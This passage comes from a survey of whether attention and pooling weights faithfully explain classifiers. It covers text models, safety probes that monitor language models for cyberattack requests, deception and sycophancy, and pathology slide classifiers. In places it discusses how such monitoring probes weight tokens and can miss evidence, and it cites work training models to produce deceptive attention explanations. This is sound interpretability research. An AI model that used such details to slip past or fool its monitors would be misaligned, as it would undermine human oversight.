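Comparisons with eye movements also measure how humanlike weights are. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) reports that, with a window of four words, models and readers focused on about 50% of the same words in one sentiment dataset and 40% in another. Random weights overlapped less with readers. For questions about a text, *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that similarity to human attention was correlated with better performance in LSTMs and convolutional networks, but not in XLNet, a transformer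 that performed best. A model can perform well without attending as people do, and a model that shares half its heavily weighted words with readers may base its prediction on the other half.

Plausible weights can also hide what a model uses. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep weight off words the models relied on, and found that the resulting weights misled readers about what drove the predictions.

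### Judging a model from its heatmaps

People often look at heatmaps to decide whether to trust a prediction. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gave 455 people 16 images each, with heatmaps from LRP, LIME or a gradient-based method, and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Participants were right 51.4% of the time on average, close to chance, while their mean confidence was 73%. They gave one answer, presumably that the model was right, in 70% of the cases where that answer was true and 67% where it was false.

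Changing the colours did not significantly affect accuracy. Participants with impaired vision felt less confident than the others, and the colours affected the size of that gap. The study had no condition without heatmaps, so it cannot show that heatmaps made people worse at the task. It also did not use attention weights, but nothing suggests that readers would do better with those.

A heatmap that correctly identifies an influential word may still not show why the word is predictive. In Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, a simple classifier learned from 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels that the word "Chicago" indicates a fake review. Qu and colleagues suggest that writers of fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names, which a heatmap highlighting "Chicago" would not show. They got this explanation by giving a language model the predictive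 words. Classifiers based on this and eight similar patterns did better on hotels in other cities than a classifier based on single words.

Written explanations can make a display seem clearer but may not help readers judge it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) added text from a language model to explanation graphics in seven scenarios. Among 128 participants, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, but they did not measure whether participants understood the models correctly. Higher trust is harmful if the graphic is a heatmap of unfaithful weights.

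### Why a few examples mislead

Papers usually have room for only a few heatmaps. For example, the comparison of AdaPool and GLOT uses two sentences. Luger and colleagues show how unrepresentative a narrow selection can be, though they studied self-attention. They examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model, that earlier research had studied for its role in measuring the length of a line. At each line break, this head attends to a previous line break.

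When Luger and colleagues looked at a broad range of texts, they found that the same head also connects the pieces of numbers and long words that the model's software has split. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and it connects "interpret" and "ability". Someone who had seen only heatmaps of text with line breaks would have missed both behaviours.

Even many heatmaps may not reveal the exact rule an attention head follows. Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not noticed in the heatmaps. A pooling layer can pose the same problem, because its scoring function may give high scores to hidden states for several unrelated reasons.

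### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

The same research is a good argument for looking at heatmaps before running experiments. In a text about basketball, another head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. This led Luger and colleagues to suspect that the head picks out items that do not belong together.

They tested the idea on 185 sentences that listed five cities in one country when one was actually elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the four cities actually in that country. But many ordinary texts did not clearly fit this pattern, so it explains only part of what the head does.

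In a text about a trip to Zambia, the heatmap showed the head attending from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a seemingly unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. Luger and colleagues traced the effect to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". They found the right position from the heatmap, but needed the experiment and the tracing to learn why it mattered.

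Pooling weights can suggest what to test. For example, if a developer notices that the pooling layer often gives high weights to reviewers' signatures, the developer can delete the signatures and rerun the model to see whether its output changes.

### What a caption should state

A reader can judge a heatmap much better if its caption gives the following information:

- whether the shades show pooling weights or self-attention weights, from which layer, and how the designer combined several heads;
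- the number of tokens, the largest and smallest weights, and the rule that converts weights into shades;
- how the designer merged word pieces, which tokens the picture omits, and how much weight those tokens held;
- the model's prediction, its probability and the correct label;
- how the author chose the text, and from how many;
- how the output changed when the author erased the largest weight, and when they replaced the word at that position.

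For network A, the caption could describe the weights this way: "The pooling weights for the five tokens range from 0.19 to 0.22 and are stretched to the full colour range. Equal weights would each be 0.20."

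## How far do the weights explain probes on language models and classifiers of tissue slides?

Most experiments on pooling weights used recurrent networks that classify reviews or news. Attention pooling has since been used in probes that monitor language models and in classifiers that diagnose disease from scanned tissue. In both, people look at the weights to see what the classifier reacted to. The two uses differ in how much the network mixes its tokens before pooling. A probe uses hidden states from a language model that has already passed information between positions for many layers, whereas the simplest slide classifiers pool patches that an encoder has processed one at a time.

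### How an attention probe computes its score

An attention probe runs on the hidden states of a frozen language model, one that stays unchanged while the probe is trained. The probe adds little computation because the model computes those states anyway. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

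Their attention probe takes one hidden state per token from a middle layer. A small network transforms each state separately into a vector gᵢ, so this step moves no information between positions. The probe has several heads, and each head k has a learned query qₖ and a learned value vector vₖ. The weight of token i in head k is

aₖᵢ = exp(qₖ · gᵢ) / (exp(qₖ · g₁) + … + exp(qₖ · gₙ))

and the probe's score f adds up one term for every head and token:

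f = sum over all k and i of aₖᵢ (vₖ · gᵢ)

The query determines how much a token counts, and the value vector determines what evidence the token supplies. The system adds a learned constant to the score, converts the sum to a probability with σ, and flags the prompt if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

Each term in the sum is a weight times evidence, so the probe gives every token a contribution as well as a weight. The table shows an invented three-token prompt and a probe with two heads.

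| Token | Head 1, weight × value | Head 2, weight × value | Contribution | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploit | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| this | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| server | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

A heatmap of the average weights would show "server" in the darkest shade, although "exploit" contributes 1.2 of the total score of 1.3. The two heads' contributions for "server" have opposite signs and nearly cancel out. Developers who have such a probe can plot the contributions with almost no extra work, so there is little reason to plot the weights alone.

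In a long prompt, the many irrelevant tokens can take up most of the softmax weight, as in Brothers's calculation. Kramár and colleagues found that softmax weighting caused too many false alarms on long prompts. Their alternative, MultiMax, takes the largest value in each head instead of an average, which also keeps a long prompt from diluting a short harmful passage. Each head's output comes from a single token, so those few tokens and their values account for the whole score.

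### Evidence that came from somewhere else

Contributions account for the sign and size of the evidence, but they are still assigned to positions rather than words. This difference is unusually clear in the training data of Bajwa and Poesio (2026), *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim.

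The deception dataset has 306 true facts, each placed in two conversations. One conversation opens with an instruction to the assistant to be honest, and the other with an instruction to be deceptive. The assistant's reply is the same unfinished fact in both, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe can use only the tokens of this reply, because the opening instruction contains the label.

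The words of the reply therefore cannot distinguish the two conversations. Self-attention must have carried whatever the probe detects from the instruction to the reply's token positions. If "Pluto" made the largest contribution, the heatmap would show that contribution correctly but leave out the word "deceptive", which caused it.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe the same property as a reason for pooling. They use probes to predict whether a language model's forecast will be correct, and note that each hidden state already contains compressed information from the tokens before it. This creates the same mixing problem for a heatmap over words. The problem may be worse here than in the classifiers tested in 2019, because training a probe cannot change what information the frozen model stores or where it stores it.

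### How the weights behave in practice

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared attention probes with probes that use mean or last-token pooling. Its attention probe adds a learned position bias to the scores, so a head can give more weight to the beginning or end of a text. EleutherAI took the hidden states from three layers of each of two small language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B.

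The test data included MOSAIC, a collection of 11 datasets with text such as news, product reviews, banking queries, biographies, computer code and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A second collection came from *Neurons in a Haystack*, earlier research on finding individual neurons that respond to particular features.

| Comparison of accuracy | MOSAIC | Neurons in a Haystack |
|---|---|---|
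| Mean and last-token pooling | Mean generally better | Last-token generally better |
| One attention head and mean pooling | Mixed | Attention better |
| Eight attention heads and the better simple method | Attention mostly better | No clear difference |

EleutherAI concluded that attention probes mostly match whichever simple method suits a dataset. Last-token pooling is a special case of the attention probe with an extreme position bias, so training could have produced its weights. The lack of a clear advantage in the last cell suggests that training often did not do so. A heatmap therefore shows where training put the weight, which may not be where the most useful hidden states are.

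EleutherAI also measured how widely the weights spread by dividing their entropy by the entropy of equal weights. This ratio varied greatly between datasets but generally rose from one head to two and from two to eight. The eight-head probe was usually the most accurate, but its weights also tended to be the least concentrated, and a reader would have to combine eight faint heatmaps into one. This makes the weights harder to use but doesn't show that they are less faithful.

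EleutherAI published the texts that most strongly activated a single-head probe for each dataset, and called the attention patterns "sometimes illuminating". Its example is the probe for biographies, which attends to words related to gender. The dataset records both occupation and gender. If the probe was predicting occupation, the pattern would suggest that it relies on stereotypes, but attention to those words is expected if it was predicting gender.

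Even in the first case, the weights would only raise the suspicion. A developer could test it by replacing "she" with "he" throughout a biography, rerunning the language model and checking whether the predicted occupation changes.

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on simple stories averaging about 225 words. They then trained probes to predict a story's topic, theme, style and narrative features from the models' hidden states. Softmax pooling was too specific, "often fixating on only a single token" instead of spreading its weight across the story. Mean pooling also performed poorly. The best method by far weighted each state by its dot product with a learned vector, without a softmax. Those weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they can't be read as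 each token's share of a total.

In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at a late position can summarize the whole story. A single dark token in a softmax heatmap is therefore not necessarily a mistake, even for a theme such as cooperation, which rarely depends on one word.

EleutherAI's probes start training with a query of zero, and those in *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) start with one close to zero. Both therefore begin with nearly equal weights on all tokens, apart from any position bias. Later differences in weight must come from training rather than from random starting values, though training can also produce arbitrary patterns by picking up chance regularities.

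Zeng and colleagues predict whether a model has answered a question about an image correctly, so that a system can pass likely failures to a larger model. On one set of questions, a last-token probe scored 3.31 AUROC points (out of 100) lower with images than with written captions. Attention pooling reduced the gap to 1.25 points. This suggests that learned pooling extracts useful information from tokens other than the last, but it is not evidence that the most heavily weighted tokens supplied that information.

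### Has anyone erased a probe's weights?

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to erase the weights of an attention probe on a language model and measure the effect on its output. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from prompts and found that changes in their probes' activations tracked changes in the model's forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.57. That experiment tests how the probes respond to evidence in the prompt, but not whether their weights identify that evidence.

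The closest experiment used image models. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) studies probes with several heads on frozen image encoders, where the tokens are patches of a photograph. The researchers replaced the weights of one head at a time with equal weights and recorded the drop in accuracy. They compared this drop with the share of that head's weight that fell inside a box around the object to be recognized.

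Heads that put more weight inside the box, and heads with more concentrated weights, caused larger drops. The weights also mattered as a group. With one encoder, a probe with 12 learned queries classified 75.1% of images correctly, compared with 68.0% for plain averaging with the same kind of value transformation.

This is good evidence that some heads' weights affect the output, but it concerns whole heads averaged over many images, so it cannot show which patch decided a particular classification. The paper also takes the weight on objects as a sign that the probes do not use shortcuts, such as recognizing a fish by the water around it. The experiment does not establish this, because self-attention in the encoder can move information about the water into the patches that show the fish.

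Running Serrano and Smith's erasure test on a text probe would take little compute, because the language model's hidden states stay fixed and the experimenter only has to recompute a short sum.

### One label for thousands of patches

Slide classifiers have received much more of this kind of testing. They use multiple-instance learning, the setting that Haab studied, in which only a whole set of items, called a bag, has a label. For a tissue slide, the bag contains all the patches. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are typically more than 1,000 patches and often more than 10,000.

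The classic rule, that a bag is positive if any item in it is positive, fits the search for metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere). It fits less well when the label is a patient's survival or a genetic mutation, which may depend on a combination of tissues.

Ilse and colleagues introduced attention pooling for this problem in 2018. In the common version, a frozen encoder turns each patch into a vector without access to the other patches.

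This kind of slide classifier encodes each patch separately, so removing a patch leaves the vectors of the others unchanged. Removal therefore has the same effect as setting the patch's weight to zero and rescaling the rest, whereas for text the two operations can have opposite effects, as in the example with three mixed positions. Poor results for these slide classifiers therefore cannot be due to mixing between patches.

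Some newer classifiers do combine information across patches before pooling. TransMIL uses self-attention between patches, and MambaMIL passes information along the sequence of patches before applying attention pooling.

### Removing the most heavily weighted tissue

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIPPO, a method that adds patches to a slide or removes them and measures how the prediction changes. The tested classifiers ignore the order of patches and accept any number of them, so removing some tissue from a slide leaves a valid input and is less disruptive than deleting words from a sentence.

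In one experiment, they trained attention-pooling models to predict survival from slides of breast cancer and melanoma, a skin cancer. They then removed the 1% of patches with the largest weights from slides in the highest and lowest quarters of predicted risk. If these patches explain a high-risk prediction, removing them should lower the predicted risk.

| Slides | Number of slides | Heaviest patches pushed against the prediction |
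|---|---|---|
| High-risk melanoma | 67 | 45% |
| High-risk breast cancer | 256 | 40% |
| Low-risk melanoma | 67 | 10% |
| Low-risk breast cancer | 256 | 8% |

In nearly half of the high-risk melanoma slides, the most heavily weighted tissue lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who took that tissue for the dangerous part of the tumour would have misread the model. The model was also weak, ranking survival correctly in only 55.7% of comparable pairs of patients, where guessing gives 50%. Neither its weights nor its contributions would therefore be a reliable guide to the disease.

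A second experiment concerned a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects the outlook for patients with certain brain tumours. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took 38 slides in which the model had missed the mutation and removed 20% of the patches. Removing the patches with the largest weights corrected the prediction in 16% of cases. HIPPO instead searched for the patches that most suppressed the mutation score, and removing those corrected the prediction in 76% of cases.

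The comparison favours the search, which selects patches by nearly the same effect that the experiment measures. A weight has no sign, so removing the heaviest patches also removes evidence for the mutation. Still, the difference is striking because the two selections had a median overlap of 70%. Two heatmaps that look almost the same can therefore differ in the patches that matter to the prediction. For one slide, the selections shared 89% of their patches, yet removing the heaviest patches raised the predicted probability of a mutation only from 0.24 to 0.30, while removing those found by the search raised it to 0.93.

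In another case, the weights did lead to the cause of an error. One model missed a metastasis and put most of its weight on fatty tissue. After Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed the fat, the model detected the metastasis, and its weights shifted towards the tumour. Adding the same fat to other slides rarely made models miss the metastases there. The fat might have supplied evidence against cancer or, like "a" in "a dull film", only diluted the evidence from the tumour.

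### Comparisons across many slide classifiers

*GCE-MIL* covers nine classifier designs and nine datasets. Keeping only the patches that attention models had selected lowered the models' F1 score, averaged over classes, by 0.078. Removing those patches barely changed the predictions, but this is weak evidence against the weights, since a large tumour may fill hundreds of patches. The drop in F1 is stronger evidence, because such redundancy should make it easier for the selected patches to be sufficient by themselves. The paper uses both results to motivate a rival method that it proposes.

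In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods on attention-pooling, transformer and MambaMIL models across ten datasets. They removed patches from the highest score down and from the lowest score up, and measured the gap between the model's outputs under the two orders, as You and colleagues had done with tokens.

They concluded that attention heatmaps were unfaithful "in almost all cases". Three methods consistently did better: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Integrated Gradients, and Single, which passes each patch through the model as if it were the entire slide.

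A patch alone in the bag always has a weight of 1, so with plain attention pooling, Single measures only the patch's evidence and ignores the weight it had in the full slide. Single's success therefore suggests that a patch's evidence alone was more useful than its weight alone. Serrano and Smith's results for text support this, since gradients with respect to the weights often ranked hidden states better than the weights did.

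Attention did poorly partly because the test requires a ranking with evidence for a class at one end and evidence against it at the other, which weights without signs cannot produce. The test is still fair to heatmaps, because someone looking for the tissue behind a diagnosis also needs to know whether each patch counts for or against it.

An overlapping team, Hense and colleagues, had reached a similar conclusion on four datasets: their adaptation of LRP gave more faithful explanations than attention did. The advantage was largest for transformers that predict biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or its cause. In one example, a model wrongly classified a head and neck tumour as negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). LRP showed evidence for the virus at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found more immune cells at the border, which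 is a known but not universal sign of HPV. The attention heatmap did not distinguish these areas or explain the negative prediction.

The weights can also fail to settle as a model trains. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) tracked four attention-based methods on two slide datasets and found that the weights oscillated from one pass through the training data to the next. A heatmap may therefore depend on when training stopped.

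### Do tumour outlines provide a check?

Researchers can check the weights on tissue slides in a way they usually can't on text. For CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph node slides, pathologists outlined the metastases in detail. Classifiers learn only from the slide labels, so researchers can use the outlines to test whether the highest weights are on tumour tissue.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues showed why passing this test is not enough. They added a blue square to every negative slide, to imitate a pen mark, and trained a model on the altered data. The model classified every test slide correctly, and on slides with metastases its weights highlighted the tumour. But removing the tumour did not change the predictions, because the model had learned to classify a slide as positive when the blue square was missing.

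The heatmap looked right because softmax had to put the weight somewhere on slides without a square, and the tumour may have stood out. No heatmap of those slides could have shown the real reason for the model's output, which was the absence of the square. LRP and contribution maps have the same limitation, because they can only assign the score to patches that are present.

Weight outside the outline is not always a mistake either. One of the models trained on the original slides classified all 129 test slides correctly. After Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed every patch that touched a tumour, it still classified 27% of the formerly positive slides as positive. Also removing the tissue within about a millimetre of the tumour reduced this to 12%. Metastases may change the tissue around them, so the model could be using a real sign of disease. A heatmap that showed this reliance would be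 faithful to the model but score worse against the outlines.

Comparisons of localization can also mix different kinds of scores. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) checks several classifiers against the CAMELYON16 outlines. For its own model, it uses each patch's evidence for the class before pooling, but for the competing models it uses attention weights or other built-in scores. An advantage over attention could therefore come partly from comparing evidence with weights. A related paper, *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), describes its attention heatmaps, with suitable caution, as qualitative evidence that pathologists reviewed.

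### Where the two uses differ

| | Attention probe on a language model | Plain attention pooling on a slide |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing before pooling | Many layers of self-attention | None between patches |
| Effect of removing a token | Can change the hidden states of later tokens | Same as erasing the patch's weight |
| Known important regions | Rarely available | Outlines for some tumours, but not for survival or most mutations |
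| Published erasure tests | Apparently none for text | Several |

A slide's weights often fail even without mixing, so mixing cannot be the only problem with heatmaps. Weights also omit the evidence. For slides, this is easy to fix by plotting contributions if the classifier after the pooling layer is linear, but contributions still do not reveal a missing blue square. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) also object that heatmaps in general do not explain how a model combines evidence from different kinds of tissue.

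A probe's contributions do not establish which words the evidence came from. Researchers could create a rough equivalent of the tumour outlines by inserting a harmful request into a long harmless document, so that they know where the relevant words are. In a left-to-right model, positions before the request cannot contain information about it, so a large contribution there would show that the probe was reacting to something else. Large contributions after the request would be ambiguous, because those positions may contain information about it. To find out, they would have to replace the request with a harmless one of the same length and see whether the later contributions disappeared.

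## Can a pooling layer be made so that its weights explain?

A heatmap of pooling weights can mislead because the encoder has mixed information between the words, because the weights leave out the evidence, or because they are spread thinly or change too easily. Researchers have proposed changes to the network for each fault and tested most of these changes for faithfulness, but often only at the hidden states rather than at the words a reader sees.

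### Keeping hidden states distinct

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making an LSTM's hidden states less similar. The first changes the encoder itself. After computing a provisional state ĥₜ for position t, it removes the component that points along the average m of the earlier states:

hₜ = ĥₜ − ((ĥₜ · m) / (m · m)) m

The resulting state is perpendicular to m. The second method, the Diversity LSTM, leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the conicity of the hidden states. The table shows its effect and the accuracy of an attention network that processes each word without context.

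| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary → Diversity | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.79% | 79.95% | 80.05% |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.49% | 88.54% | 88.29% |
| Yelp | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.60% | 95.40% | 92.85% |
| Amazon | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.73% | 92.90% | 87.88% |
| CNN news questions | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.07% | 58.19% | 37.40% |

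On the two sets of film reviews, the Diversity LSTM was about as accurate as the network without context, which doesn't mix information between tokens and so doesn't need the penalty. The method is more useful on Yelp and Amazon reviews, where context improves accuracy and the penalty lowers it by less than a point. On the news questions, the penalty lowered accuracy by almost five points.

Mohankumar and colleagues tested faithfulness by erasing hidden states in order of weight, as Serrano and Smith had done. On several datasets, their model's decisions changed after far fewer erasures than the ordinary LSTM's. This shows that the weights rank hidden states better, but an encoder could have hidden states that differ greatly from one another and still store each word's information one position to the right, in which case the heatmap would shade the wrong word every time.

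In another test, which does concern words, they trained a separate network to pick a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label, and measured how much of the pooling weight fell on those words. On SST the share rose from 35% to 62%, even though the set shrank from 24% to 17.5% of the text. On Amazon reviews the share rose only from 35% to 40%, while the set grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the weights were less concentrated on the selected words than before.

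They also asked 15 computer science graduates to compare heatmaps. The graduates preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps for 72% of Yelp reviews and 99% of simple questions about short stories. One likely reason is that the weight on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. These preferences measure plausibility, so the erasure and word-selection tests are better evidence.

### Tying hidden states to their own words

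Tutek and Šnajder addressed the position problem more directly, by training the encoder to keep information about each word at that word's position. In one version, called tying, the training loss includes the average squared distance between each hidden state and the input vector of its word. In another, the encoder is also trained to predict randomly masked words, as BERT was in its original training.

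The table compares tying with ordinary training, both with the tanh scoring formula. The loss is the drop in F1 when equal weights replace the learned ones after training. The last column shows the average probability the classifier computes from a single hidden state. A value of 0.5 would mean no evidence either way.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary → tying | Loss with equal weights, ordinary → tying | Single-state probability, ordinary → tying |
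|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 → 83.5 | 2.8 → 7.0 | 0.71 → 0.59 |
| IMDB | 88.3 → 87.1 | 10.0 → 56.2 | 0.63 → 0.53 |
| AG News | 95.9 → 95.0 | 2.3 → 3.3 | 0.89 → 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 → 91.4 | 9.8 → 39.7 | 0.81 → 0.58 |
| Anemia | 92.4 → 91.3 | 21.6 → 31.4 | 0.57 → 0.53 |

Most hidden states became nearly neutral, leaving a few that could decide the label, so the network depended much more on which states received the weight. F1 fell by about one point. Simply attaching the word's input vector to its hidden state had a less consistent effect. It increased the loss on 20 Newsgroups to 25.0 but barely changed it on IMDB, perhaps because the classifier could ignore the attached vector.

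As noted earlier, the large losses do not show that the largest weight marks the most important word. On the anemia records, with tying and dot-product scoring, equal weights reduced F1 from 91 to 0, so the network no longer correctly identified any positive record. Equal weights dilute the evidence from a few decisive words, and the classifier's constant term may then determine every prediction.

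Tutek and Šnajder estimated how much information each hidden state shares with its input word, and found a clear increase. They did not erase words or ask people to judge the heatmaps. In their preliminary tests with deeper encoders, the benefit shrank. On IMDB, replacing the weights in the tied network lowered the score by 56.2 points with one recurrent layer and by 7.6 with three. They say their methods are "by no means" foolproof, since one bad explanation can do harm if someone relies on it.

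### Scaling weights and multiplying by gradients

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score that is the same in every text. The pooled vector becomes

z = a₁s₁h₁ + a₂s₂h₂ + … + aₙsₙhₙ

where sᵢ is the score of the word at position i. In the simplest version, the network learns one number per word and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's input vector. The idea is to bring information about the word itself, free of context, back into the average.

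With a linear classifier, a token's contribution is now aᵢsᵢeᵢ, so a heatmap of the weights aᵢ omits sᵢ as well as eᵢ. The gradient with respect to aᵢ is sᵢeᵢ, and multiplying it by the weight recovers the contribution. Scaling should therefore improve explanations based on this product more than those based on the weight alone.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this by deleting words from the input, which is closer to what a reader wants to know than erasing hidden states. The table shows averages over five encoders and five datasets for the simplest version with the tanh formula.

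| Words ranked by | Decisions changed by deleting the top word, ordinary → scaled | Share of words deleted before the decision changes, ordinary → scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8.4% → 7.3% | 44% → 39% |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7% → 14.0% | 32% → 17% |

Scaling made the plain weight slightly worse at identifying the single most important word, but it improved the product considerably, especially for long texts. In hospital records averaging 2,180 words, changing the decision took about 44 deletions instead of 220. The F1 scores stayed close to those of the ordinary networks and were sometimes higher.

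Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their method needed fewer deletions than leave-one-out, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those three methods to ordinary networks and their own to scaled ones. Scaling usually reduced the number of deletions for the other methods too, so the scaled networks may change their decisions more easily. The methods would have to be compared on the same network to show which one ranks tokens better.

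### Additive pooling

Multiplying the weight by the evidence gives exact contributions only if the classifier is linear. If a classifier g has further nonlinear layers, the pooled vector passes through them as a whole, and there is no single correct way to divide the output among the tokens. Additive pooling, which Javed and colleagues proposed for tissue slides in 2022, changes the order of the two steps:

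| Pooling | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard | S = g(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ) |
| Additive | S = g(a₁h₁) + g(a₂h₂) + … + g(aₙhₙ) |

In the additive version, the classifier scores each weighted patch separately, so g(aᵢhᵢ) is patch i's contribution and the contributions add up to S. If g is linear without a constant term, the two formulas are the same. The attention probe of Kramár and colleagues is also additive, because each head's score is a sum of one term per token.

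With additive pooling, however, the classifier scores each patch separately, so it can no longer respond to combinations of patches. Suppose two patches have weighted states of 1 each, and the classifier g(x) is x − 1.5 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Standard pooling gives g(2) = 0.5, although either patch alone would score 0. Additive pooling gives g(1) + g(1) = 0. An additive network can still account for combinations through the softmax weights or through an encoder that mixes patches, but mixing makes the contributions harder to interpret.

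Additive contributions are faithful to the final sum by construction, so this needs no experiment. But like other contribution maps, an additive heatmap does not undo mixing in the encoder or show that a blue square is missing.

*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) raises a different objection, that an additive heatmap gives users limited insight because it only highlights regions. A pathologist can see which tissue affected the prediction but not what the model recognized there. SI-MIL, another design for slides, uses measurable properties of cell nuclei instead, but it gets them from a separate network and inherits that network's errors.

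Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, used a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts. This network rewrites each patch's vector as a combination of a few recurring features. Their classifier uses these features, lets people intervene in its decisions, and was about as accurate as leading slide classifiers on two datasets. The result is evidence that the design need not reduce accuracy much, but it is little help in judging how faithful the explanations are.

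### Sparse weights

Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, chooses the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores, and often sets many of them to exactly zero. For the scores 0, 2 and 1 in the "a dreadful film" example, softmax gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, while sparsemax gives 0, 1 and 0. The sparsemax heatmap would have a single dark word, which looks like a clearer explanation.

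Meister and colleagues tested this by comparing the weights with the gradient importance of the words and of the hidden states. The table shows the average Kendall's tau.

| Encoder and dataset | Words, softmax → sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax → sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
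| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

Agreement between the weights and the importance of hidden states mostly rose, while agreement with the importance of words fell or stayed about the same in all but one case. The rise for hidden states is partly automatic, because a state with a weight of zero has no effect on the average, so its gradient is also zero and it comes last in both rankings.

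The encoders kept mixing words. With the BiLSTM on IMDB, the measure of how widely influence on a hidden state is spread across words went from 0.71 to 0.72. A sparse heatmap can therefore show which few positions the pooling layer used, but the hidden state at each position may draw on dozens of words. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may lead an encoder to mix more, and conclude that there is no good reason yet to think sparsity makes the weights easier to interpret. They mention one contrary finding, by Treviso and Martins, who used a different measure of how useful an explanation is.

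Sparsity may be more useful inside the encoder, where it limits the mixing. In an experiment from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), two small transformers learned to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary one attended to many positions at once. The sparse one first attended to the digits it had to add, and then to the carried digit only when there was one. Both gave correct answers. We can recognize the sparse pattern as sensible because we know the steps of addition, but we have no such steps to compare with for a film review.

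*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes how researchers have since extended this kind of training to language models. It lists the need to fine-tune an already trained model as the main drawback. If a pooling layer followed such an encoder, a developer could trace a heavily weighted position back to a short list of words. Erasure tests would be needed to check whether that list was complete and faithful.

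### Stable weights

Small changes to a text can also change the weights and the prediction. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classified "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with a probability of 99.9%. Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changed the prediction to positive, with a probability of 59.2%.

Their remedy replaces the ordinary weights with new ones that meet three conditions. The predictions must stay close to the original ones, the most heavily weighted tokens must largely stay the same, and small changes to the new weights must barely affect the predictions. With these weights, the network still gave the altered sentence a 98.9% probability of being negative. F1 on SST with a BiLSTM fell only from 0.809 to 0.802.

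Hu and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how much it changes when only those tokens remain. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The third measure, sensitivity, comes from earlier work by Yin and colleagues, and lower values are better. The new weights did better than ordinary attention on all three measures, for all four datasets and all three encoders.

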